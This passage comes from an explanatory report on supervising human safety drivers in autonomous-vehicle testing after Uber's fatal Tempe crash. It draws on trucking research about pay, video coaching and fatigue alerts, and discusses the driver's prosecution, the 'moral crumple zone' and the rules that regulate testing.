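Uber suspended road testing after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It laid off hundreds of safety drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), and replaced them with "mission specialists", who received more training. Its internal review recommended performance measures that, unlike the old bonus criteria, would cover attentiveness and reward safety.

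Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The table shows the main changes for the people in the car.

| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Maximum time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |
| Compulsory break | After 4.5 hours | After 2 hours |
| Camera facing the driver | Managers occasionally reviewed footage | Automatic alert, with a report to a supervisor |
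| Phone and disciplinary rules | Part of a larger booklet | Separate documents that each driver signed |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off in automated mode | Always on |

The new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and a supervisor then reviewed the video. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching. A driver who looked away for that long could now expect the company to find out almost every time.

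Whether the chime would have prevented the Tempe crash depends on its timing. It would almost certainly have sounded during Vasquez's 26.5-second look, and hearing it might have changed how she behaved for the rest of the trip. During her final look, a chime after three seconds would have come about three seconds before the impact, early enough for a quick driver to stop, but a chime after five seconds would have come too late. Sixteen of her 23 looks in the last three minutes lasted less than three seconds, so a driver who kept glancing down briefly might never set it off.

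The shorter shifts likely reduced fatigue, but the compulsory break probably still came too late to prevent most of the vigilance decrement. The new route was even more repetitive than the old one. At 25 mph without stops, a driver on the one-mile loop could pass the same buildings nearly 50 times in two hours. The second specialist may have helped more, since Uber now expected that person to watch the road as well as take notes.

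The NTSB concluded that the second person and the live monitoring only began to address Uber's oversight failures. Nobody can tell how much either improved safety, because Uber introduced them together and also lowered its speeds, re-enabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and corrected its software. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without a driver's help.

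## Do higher wages, cameras and coaching make professional drivers safer?

Trucking companies have tried higher pay, cameras and coaching on far more drivers than any test fleet employs. Crashes fell sharply at one large company that raised wages, but much of the drop may have come from a change in who was driving. Cameras reduced risky driving most when supervisors reviewed the videos with drivers. It is less clear that higher pay or cameras made drivers more attentive, because most of the behaviour that coaching targeted was deliberate.

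### One company's pay rise

J.B. Hunt, one of the largest trucking companies in the United States, had a driver turnover of 96% in 1995, according to Belzer (2023) in *The Economics of Long Work Hours*. In February 1997 the company raised wages by an average of 39.1%. Drivers got the higher rate per mile whatever their safety record, so the raise was more like a higher flat wage than a bonus for careful driving.

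The economist Michael Belzer and his colleagues compared the 13 months before Hunt announced the raise with the 13 months after it took effect. The higher pay was associated with about 50% fewer crashes, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), an expert review that the US Congress requested.

A company can halve its crash rate in this way without any driver becoming more careful. Suppose novices have three crashes per million miles and experienced drivers have one. If novices drive three-quarters of the miles, the fleet averages 2.5 crashes per million miles. If their share falls to one-eighth, the average falls to 1.25. Hunt made this kind of change when it raised pay, since it also closed its training schools and began hiring experienced drivers. Its stated policy was also to keep only the safest of its existing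 drivers.

Rodriguez, Rocha and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Truck Driver Wages and Working Conditions on Highway Safety*, analysed the records of 11,540 Hunt drivers. The average driver was in the data for about nine months and had 0.38 crashes costing $500 or more, regardless of fault. More than three-quarters had none. The researchers analysed drivers' pay when hired separately from the size of any later raise. This is useful because starting pay affects whom a company can attract, while a raise goes to people who already work there.

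Starting pay was much more strongly associated with crashes than later raises were. Each extra cent per mile, on an average of 30 cents, was associated with about 8% fewer expected crashes. Each percentage point of a later raise was associated with only 0.23% fewer, or about 9% for the average raise. Belzer's summary of the Hunt research gives a similar contrast from a different statistical method. A 10% higher starting rate was associated with a 34% lower probability of a crash, but a 10% raise with only a 6% lower probability. At that rate, a 39% raise would be associated with a fall of about 20%. Even if all of that fall came from the same people driving better, it would explain less than half of the 50% reduction.

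Drivers hired after the raise were no safer than earlier ones once the 2003 model allowed for pay and other differences. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the raise brought in safer drivers, because the new drivers started on higher pay, and the researchers treat pay as a stand-in for qualities they could not observe, such as driving experience and temperament. If the new recruits were better drivers, their safety could appear in the model as an effect of pay.

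*Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006) provides the best evidence that existing drivers improved. Crashes fell among drivers who worked for Hunt under both pay rates, even after controlling for their earlier driving experience and what they gained on the job. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but this reduced crashes only by keeping older, more experienced people.

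One likely bias would have made this result harder to find. If Hunt dismissed some drivers after crashes, those who stayed would include some who had just been lucky in the first period, so crashes among the drivers who stayed should have gone up in the second.

However, Hunt introduced its new policies across the company, so no comparable group of drivers went without the raise. Other management changes could have made the same drivers safer. The National Academies call the evidence that pay itself reduces fatigue and crashes "not persuasive". The 2006 result makes some effect on existing drivers plausible, but the size of that effect is unknown.

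### How pay could affect attention

Belzer gives two reasons why the same person might drive more safely for more money. The first is that drivers who earn more than other employers would pay them have a reason to avoid anything that might get them fired. This is a form of deterrence, so it works mainly on risks that drivers choose to take.

The second reason is that better-paid drivers can afford to work less. Belzer estimates from a survey of 233 drivers in 1997 and 1998 that drivers paid about 31 cents a mile worked nearly 70 hours a week, while those paid about 39 cents worked 60. The estimate is rough, because the model explains only 16% of the variation in hours. But more time to sleep could reduce lapses.

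A safety driver with hourly pay and a fixed shift has less freedom to give up pay for more rest. A higher wage might still help a driver who also works for a ride-hailing app, if it made the second job unnecessary.

Crash rates are a poor measure of drivers' attention. In a 2006 government study of 967 crashes involving large trucks, whose results the National Academies reproduce, investigators noted inattention in 8.5% of the trucks, external distraction in 8.0%, a failure to look properly in 13.2% and fatigue in 13.0%. Driving too fast for the conditions was more common than any of these, at 22.9%.

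If higher pay had prevented every crash that involved one of those four attention problems, it would have cut the total by at most 43%. The pay rise was accompanied by a 50% fall, so it probably changed other things too, such as drivers' speed or skill. This comparison is rough because Hunt's records covered many minor crashes, which may have different causes.

### Pay by the mile and safety bonuses

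Pay for most long-distance drivers in this part of the industry already depends on how far they drive, so they can earn more by driving faster or for longer. In 2000 Monaco and Williams found in a survey of 537 drivers that those paid by the hour were about 10% less likely to have crashed than those paid by the mile. Among drivers paid by the mile, those with higher rates had fewer crashes. Hourly jobs differ from mileage jobs in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that mileage pay causes crashes, but it is a reason not to pay safety drivers by distance.

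Some carriers pay safety bonuses, which are the closest thing in trucking to paying for good monitoring. There is little evidence on whether they work. One analysis of 247 drivers linked fewer crashes to a group of variables that included safety bonuses, but the group also included health cover, paid leave, productivity bonuses and pay for time spent not driving. The drivers reported their own crashes, and some may have left crashes out.

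Comparisons between companies give conflicting results. In data from 1998, carriers with higher starting pay had fewer crashes. A similar analysis of 2018 data linked above-average pay to more crashes, perhaps because it lacked information on unpaid work. Belzer's latest research, on carriers that operate within a single state, found that 1% more pay went with 1% fewer crashes, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers. At Hunt, 1% more pay went with 3% to 4% fewer crashes.

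A well-managed carrier may both pay more and have fewer crashes, without the higher pay preventing the crashes. The National Academies followed 1,365 carriers for 14 years and found that those that were safer in one year tended to be safer in other years. Nearly all such carriers pay by the mile and lose drivers quickly, so management is an obvious candidate for what sets the safest apart, although according to the review little is known about how they achieve their results.

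### Video and coaching

Companies that monitor truck drivers often use a recorder that saves a short video when the truck brakes or swerves hard. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested one for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US truck safety regulator. The agency's report, *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), describes their experiment at two carriers, each with recorders in 50 trucks.

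The recorders gave drivers no feedback for the first four weeks. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed whenever the device saved a video, and safety managers reviewed the more serious recordings with drivers. Recorded events fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles at one carrier and from 4.0 to 1.9 at the other. Severe events fell by 59% and 44%, but there were so few (16 and 28 in all) that chance could explain the declines.

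The study had no control group, and its analysis left out 23 of the 100 drivers, some of whom had quit. Counting recorded events can also exaggerate the benefit. A driver who learns to brake gently triggers fewer recordings, so fewer recordings show that driver on the phone, even if the driver uses it as much as before.

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports a stronger test at 20 sites of two companies, one making local deliveries and the other supporting oil and gas operations. The researchers installed recorders in 315 vehicles and followed them for about two years. Some sites got warning lights alone and later lights with coaching, others got the two in the opposite order, and a control group got neither. The researchers assigned the oil and gas sites at random but not the delivery sites. Every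 site displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' combined record.

To avoid the problem of gentler braking, the researchers kept the trigger at one sensitive setting and took one random recording per vehicle per day. Staff at the recorder's supplier then rated the behaviour in each recording. The table shows the share of recordings that contained seriously risky driving.

| Period | Sites with feedback | Control sites |
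|---|---|---|
| Start, no individual feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| End, no individual feedback | 4.8% | 10.6% |

(The control figure of 9.8% is an average over both middle periods.)

Bell and colleagues report that coaching by supervisors cut the odds of serious risky driving by 48% relative to the trend at control sites. Instant warning lights alone cut them by 14%, a reduction that could easily be due to chance.

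The raw counts suggest a smaller benefit from coaching than the published ratio of 0.52. The odds fell by 46% with coaching and by 24% at the control sites, a ratio of 0.72. The published ratio is almost exactly the square of 0.72, as it would be if the calculation had added the changes in the two coached groups instead of averaging them. If this is what happened, the difference between coaching and no coaching is still statistically significant, but coaching reduced the odds by closer to a quarter than a half.

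The coaching mostly addressed drivers' choices. In the recordings with serious risky driving, 36% of the coded behaviours were unsafe stopping, such as rolling through a stop sign, 20% were unfastened seat belts, and 14% were use of a hand-held phone or other device. Signs of fatigue made up 2%, and failures of awareness, such as not scanning the road ahead, made up less than 1%. The trial is good evidence that coaching can change habits a supervisor can see on video. It provides very little evidence about unnoticed lapses, because a camera triggered by harsh manoeuvres does not record a driver daydreaming on a straight road.

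Coaching seems to work better when it comes within a week of the incident, according to another Virginia Tech study described in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022).

### After the coaching stops

The gains in Bell and colleagues' trial lasted after the lights and coaching stopped, and risky driving at those sites was lowest in the final period. Drivers may have formed better habits, but the cameras were still recording, and supervisors could ask to see a video if they thought it necessary. Drivers who had already been coached might well have thought they could be called to another meeting.

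The result for seat belts is less clear. Unbelted driving at the coached sites fell from 21% of recordings at the start to about 15%, and stayed there when coaching ended. But belt use also improved at the control sites, so the researchers could not show that coaching had a lasting effect.

It is also unclear whether coaching prevents crashes. Bell and colleagues mention a smaller project with 37 vehicles, where the cost of crashes fell by 86% from the three years before coaching to the three years after. The project had no control group and did not report how far the vehicles travelled. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research that ran the Bell trial, still asks whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash.

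### Alerts for sleepy and distracted drivers

Some cameras monitor the driver continuously instead of being triggered by a harsh manoeuvre. Between 2011 and 2015, an Australian freight company used one that detected when a driver's eyes had been closed for at least 1.5 seconds. At first the system recorded these episodes silently. Later it sounded an alarm and vibrated the seat. In the final stage, a monitoring centre also alerted the company, which could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement.

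The drivers had 56 episodes per 1,000 hours in the silent period, 18 with the alarm and 1.3 when the company was also notified. As in the Bell trial, the device achieved much more when people were also involved. The last figure may be low partly because dispatchers took tired drivers off the road, so it doesn't show that drivers became much better at fighting sleep. The stages also ran one after another with no control group, and the company was running a wider fatigue programme.

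Alerts may have drawbacks too. In the *Pilot Test of Fatigue Management Technologies*, 38 truck drivers used devices that gave them feedback about their sleep, drowsiness and lane-keeping. The feedback made them less drowsy at night and steadier in their lane. But tests suggested that their reaction times suffered, apparently because responding to the devices took attention and effort. A safety driver who has to keep responding to a warning system might likewise have less attention left for the road.

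Many partly automated cars now use cameras to warn drivers who look away. The warning gives drivers a reason to look back at the road, but it can't make them think about what they see. Eyes on the road are weak evidence that a driver is taking in the scene, though closed eyes almost certainly mean the driver is missing it.

A crude gaze-tracking system might also flag good driving as distraction, because a good safety driver checks mirrors, looks down side streets and glances at the software's display. If the company punishes drivers for being flagged often, they may learn to stare straight ahead and miss somebody approaching from the side.

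The problem gets worse once gaze becomes a target. Suppose a driver spends 15% of his time looking at a phone, 5% facing the road with his mind elsewhere, and the other 80% paying attention. He is attentive for 94% of the time he faces the road. If an alert ends the phone use but a third of the time saved goes to daydreaming, the camera records his eyes on the road 100% of the time, but he is attentive for only 90% of it.

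The alert would still help, since in this example it halves his inattention. The danger is that the company would think it had solved the problem.

An experiment could measure how much of the improvement is real by giving gaze alerts to some drivers but not others, then making the automation fail in an obvious way while the driver's eyes are on the road. If the alerts make people attend, more of the drivers who have them should take over in time. If the alerts only change where people look, those drivers will look at the road for longer but miss more of the failures that happen while they are looking.

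### Safety drivers in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can't easily judge how today's companies use these measures. Recent reporting on safety drivers at Waymo and Zoox is about injuries and draws on workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. As Richman recounts, one Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. In another Waymo car, the moving steering wheel caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Zoox drivers said in July 2026 that their cars still braked too sharply, and one employee said the whole system sometimes shut down at speed.

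Such injuries are an unintended incentive that probably keeps some drivers alert, at least for a while. But a driver who has hurt a hand may prefer to keep it away from the wheel, which would slow the next takeover. A driver who expects the car to brake too much may also be less prepared when it fails to brake.

A former Tesla employee has alleged dangerous robotaxi testing in Texas, citing collisions and a lack of oversight. The complaint does not establish what oversight Tesla provides.

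These accounts do not include what Waymo, Zoox, Tesla or their contractors pay safety drivers, how often anyone reviews video of them, or how many have been fired for inattention. Comparable details about Uber became public through a federal investigation of a death and interviews with former staff.

To judge a company's current arrangements, an outsider would need to know how the company chooses which video to review, what share of that video shows a distracted driver, and what the company does when it finds one. It would also help to know whether needless takeovers count against a driver.

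### From driving to watching

Evidence from truck drivers probably applies best to safety drivers when the problem is sleep or phone use. A person whose eyes are closed cannot see a hazard, whether that person or a computer is steering. Video can also show a supervisor that a safety driver is using a phone, and Bell and colleagues' results suggest that talking to the driver about it would help.

The usual trigger for recording, a sudden movement of the vehicle, would not work for safety drivers, though. A truck driver who stops paying attention may drift and then swerve, or brake late and hard, but an automated car can drive smoothly with nobody watching. Its harshest movements come from software mistakes and sudden takeovers, so a company that scored safety drivers on harsh braking would give its best marks to people who never intervened. Supervisors would need to choose clips at random,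 or pick moments when the car did something questionable and the driver did not react.

The benefits of higher wages may carry over less well to safety drivers. Hunt used higher pay to attract experienced truck drivers, and that experience reduces crashes. Companies can also hire experienced drivers to supervise automated cars, and they may recognise a developing hazard sooner. But a trucker's record comes from years of steering, braking and correcting small errors, so it does not show how well that person can stay ready with nothing to do. Higher pay might still bring in better monitors if the company could recognise them when they applied.

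Truck drivers also get more chances than safety drivers to practise what they are coached to do. A truck driver who has learned to leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead can practise on every journey, while a safety driver who has learned to intervene sooner may wait days for a chance.

A company could test coaching on its own safety drivers with a trial like Bell and colleagues', but crashes and missed failures would be too rare to show whether it worked. If each of 250 drivers missed one serious failure every ten years, the fleet would record about 25 a year. A 20% improvement would prevent five, but the total would typically vary by at least that much from year to year by chance. The company would do better to coach drivers at randomly chosen depots and compare their responses to staged failures with those of drivers at the other depots.

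## Does holding the driver responsible prevent crashes or only move the blame?

Punishing a safety driver can prevent crashes if it deters something drivers choose to do and comes soon enough to change their behavior. The prosecution after the Tempe crash concerned such a choice, but it ended more than five years after Elaine Herzberg's death. No criminal court considered Uber's choices about staffing, supervision and braking.

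### Who answered for the crash

Prosecutors considered the company's criminal liability first. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). The office sent the case back to Maricopa County for a decision on whether to charge the driver, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

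That was eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation. The NTSB named Rafaela Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed five contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers, its lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019).

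In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, and nobody else, for negligent homicide. She faced four to eight years in prison, according to Wired. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) describes the hearing. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

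The two offences require different states of mind. Under Arizona case law summarised in vLex's *§ 6.3 Definitions*, people are criminally negligent if they are unaware of a serious risk and their failure to notice it is grossly negligent, and reckless if they know about the risk and consciously disregard it. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines endangerment as "recklessly endangering another person". Vasquez therefore exchanged a charge that could fit a driver who never noticed the danger for a lighter one that implies she knew about it. However, this was a plea bargain, so no jury decided what she knew.

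Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for a sum the daughter said was in the low millions, and later with Herzberg's parents and son. American employers are generally liable for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so blaming Vasquez would not have spared Uber these payments. Only Vasquez was held criminally liable, and she also took much of the public blame.

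### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can play a similar role for automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because their instruments misled them about the amount of water in the system. Managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks, but news coverage focused on human error. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying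 hours monitoring automation. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

Elish also discusses Tempe in an article published before the indictment. Her concept explains the treatment of Uber better than the case against Vasquez. The plant operators and the pilots were trying to do their jobs with confusing information. Vasquez could have stopped the car by braking, and she only had to look up to see why she should. Still, prosecutors charged one person over a crash for which the NTSB had found six causes and contributing factors, which is the kind of imbalance Elish warned about.

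People don't always blame the human. In three studies of crashes under shared control, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that participants often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in the same role. But the same team later found that people blame the car less than the driver when both make mistakes, as both did in Tempe. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews other research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought humans had less control.

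The order in which facts become public may also affect who gets blamed. Elish contrasts her main examples with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press covered those accidents, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer's software. Within days of the Tempe crash, police released video of Vasquez looking down, while the NTSB's full account of Uber's failings took 20 months.

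### What nobody can do

Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If so, it is unfair to punish a safety driver for failing to stay perfectly attentive. The NTSB concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. On the website Visual Expert, Green argues that the board contradicted this finding when it named Vasquez's inattention as the cause. But the NTSB does not assign fault, and a driver's inattention can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a crash.

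*Accidents and Aggregates*, a law review article, points out that nobody can be perfectly consistent at a precaution that requires constant repetition, such as scanning the road. A safety driver who is attentive for 99.9% of an eight-hour shift is still inattentive for 29 seconds, which adds up to two hours over 250 shifts. If the car fails during one of those lapses, a court that looks only at the moment of the crash would see negligence, even though the driver had been more careful than almost anyone could be.

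In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat argue that a lapse is not necessarily negligent, because reasonable people lapse from time to time. In *Liability for Lapses* (2008), they suggest a defence for people who have taken reasonable care to keep their lapses rare. They add that holding people liable for every lapse may push them towards activities with fewer lapses but more risk overall. A doctor, for example, might choose a more dangerous treatment because it requires less continuous attention.

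Under such a rule, a court would ask whether a safety driver had slept enough, put their phone out of reach and asked for a break when drowsy. A driver who had done all this would have a defence if they then daydreamed for five seconds, but a driver who had started a television programme before setting off would not.

### How punishment discourages reporting

Another objection to punishment is that it stops people from reporting their mistakes. In aviation, the principle of just culture protects people who make honest errors, so that others can learn from those errors, but still allows punishment for recklessness and deliberate violations. *Procedural justice for all* contrasts it with "blame culture", in which authorities may use people's own safety reports to hold them legally accountable.

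Denmark put the principle into law in 2001. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes a compulsory, confidential reporting system that guarantees pilots and air traffic controllers immunity from penalties for incidents they report. Breaching that confidentiality is an offence. Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75% under the new system, according to a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

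The Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from immunity. A rise in reports also doesn't prove that flying became safer. But Dekker and Laursen say that reports increased hugely in every system that switched to confidential reporting, and that the consensus is that fear of retribution makes people less willing to report. According to Moxon in FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, has also warned that unwarranted prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture with few reports.

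Uber lost useful information when it dismissed Adam Caplinger, the Pittsburgh driver who had reported himself. Managers told him they had to set an example. They could have treated his report as an early warning that drivers without a partner would soon be tempted by their phones.

Reporting also has limits. Drivers can report feeling drowsy or reacting late, but they can't report lapses they didn't notice, such as the typing that Caplinger discovered only on video. Drivers who enjoy watching television at work are unlikely to report it, even with immunity.

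### Choice and lapse

Vasquez chose to start a video before a shift she was supposed to spend watching the road. Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching. Some of her fellow drivers blamed her too. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photo at work, told Wired that her behaviour was far worse than his.

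Just culture would not protect deliberate streaming either. If a company caught a driver doing it and took no action, other drivers could reasonably conclude that the company did not intend to enforce its phone rule. Suspending or dismissing the driver at that point, without waiting for a crash, could prevent harm.

Vasquez's lawyers disputed that she was watching the programme. They said it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee. This version contradicted the NTSB's conclusion and her earlier account. If the lawyers were right, she still chose to look away, but Uber could have removed that temptation by blocking the app while the car was moving.

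Individual choices can also be predictable. In 2013 Google asked employees to supervise self-driving cars on their commutes and be ready to take over. Some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or slept on the highway. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to do without human supervision. Most of these people could have behaved better, but Google had good reason to expect the next group to act the same way. Likewise, a driver can be to blame for picking up a phone, and the employer for a setup in which some drivers were bound to do so.

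### When a sanction prevents harm

A sanction works as a safety measure only if drivers can avoid lapses by making an effort and somebody is likely to detect a lapse. Drivers also need to face the consequences, or see others face them, before anyone gets hurt. The table applies these tests to four kinds of inattention, using Uber's occasional video checks before the crash and the live gaze alerts it introduced afterwards.

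| Failure | Can effort prevent it? | Detected by occasional checks? | Detected by live gaze alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video | Yes | Seldom | Almost always, if looks are long |
| Glancing briefly at a phone | Yes | Seldom | Often not |
| Dozing off | Partly, through sleep and breaks | Seldom | Probably |
| Daydreaming while facing the road | Only a little | No | No |

A sanction is most likely to prevent harm in the first row, provided the company has live alerts. In the last row, punishment after a crash does little beyond assigning blame. Courts may also punish for reasons other than safety, such as what they believe a victim's family deserves.

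The Vasquez prosecution came too late to affect the drivers she had worked with. She was indicted 29 months after the crash and pleaded guilty 64 months after it. By then Uber had laid off those drivers and sold its self-driving division. The case may have persuaded safety drivers at other companies to put their phones away, but there seems to be no evidence on whether it did.

Any such effect would probably be small. In the earlier deterrence example, the risk of a crash gave each look at a phone an expected cost of $10. If the threat of prosecution doubled what a crash cost the driver, the expected cost of each look would rise to $20. A company could achieve the same increase by catching two phone uses in 1,000 instead of one, if each driver it caught lost $10,000 through dismissal.

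### What the employer can change

The employer decides how many people ride in the car, how long they work, what alerts they get and whether the car's emergency braking stays on. These measures can work even when the driver isn't paying attention, as Volvo's automatic braking did in simulations of the crash.

A company that bears only part of the cost of a crash may spend too little on such measures. Uber says cost was not a factor in its decision to remove the second person. Driving the fleet's 84,000 miles a week at an average of 25 mph takes 3,360 hours, so a second person earning $22 an hour would have cost about $3.8 million a year. If a fleet with one person per car had a fatal crash every two years, and a second person prevented half of these crashes, the company would spend about $15 million for each death prevented. If a death cost the company only a settlement of a few million dollars,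 the second person would look like a waste of money.

Uber's losses from the Tempe crash went beyond the settlements. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company had to abandon its largest test site. But the financial damage was limited. In April 2019, a month after prosecutors cleared Uber, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving division at a valuation of $7.25 billion. The company was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility", according to a technical programme manager who phoned the Tempe police during their investigation.

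The governor's suspension was better suited to preventing another crash than the prosecution was, because it took effect quickly and applied to the organisation that controlled staffing and braking. But like the prosecution, it came only after somebody had died.

### Where the rules put the burden

Under an Arizona executive order of 1 March 2018, a company testing with nobody in the car had to give the state a written statement that, among other things, the car could bring itself to a safe stop if its software failed. A company testing with a person in the car had only to follow existing laws and regulations. The order thus relied on the safety driver as a safeguard but did not require companies to show how they would keep that driver attentive.

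The NTSB wanted states to require a plan for managing drivers' inattention, and to have experts review it, before allowing tests. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require safety assessments from companies and evaluate them. In a letter to the Department of Transportation, the NTSB (2021) complained that NHTSA had not responded acceptably and that state rules were still a patchwork. Later that year NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but such reports can reveal dangerous practices only after a collision.

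California's vehicle code counts the person in the driver's seat as the operator of an autonomous vehicle, even when the software is driving. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a car with nobody at the wheel breaks a traffic law. So responsibility for traffic violations moves more clearly to the company once it removes the safety driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring a company to take responsibility for how a car drives if the government has authorised it as self-driving. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over if the car signals for it and gives enough time. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold or falsify important safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Regulators can therefore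 act against a company before a crash. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

This immunity would not have helped Vasquez. Under the Act, a car does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it to intervene immediately, which is a safety driver's job. A safety driver in a British prototype is still legally its driver and can be prosecuted for causing a death. The employer may also be prosecuted. Under a separate 2007 law, a company is guilty of corporate manslaughter if someone dies because of a gross breach of its duty of care and the way senior managers organised its work played a substantial part in that breach.

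Regulators could use testing permits to put pressure on employers before anyone is killed. Each week, a regulator could randomly select one short clip of each driver and suspend testing if too many clips showed a distracted driver. A fleet of 250 drivers would provide about 1,000 clips a month. If drivers were distracted in 5% of them, the monthly count of such clips would usually be between about 36 and 64, so a rise to 10% would be obvious within a month. The regulator would have to select the clips itself, because a company at risk of suspension would have an incentive to choose ones that showed attentive drivers.
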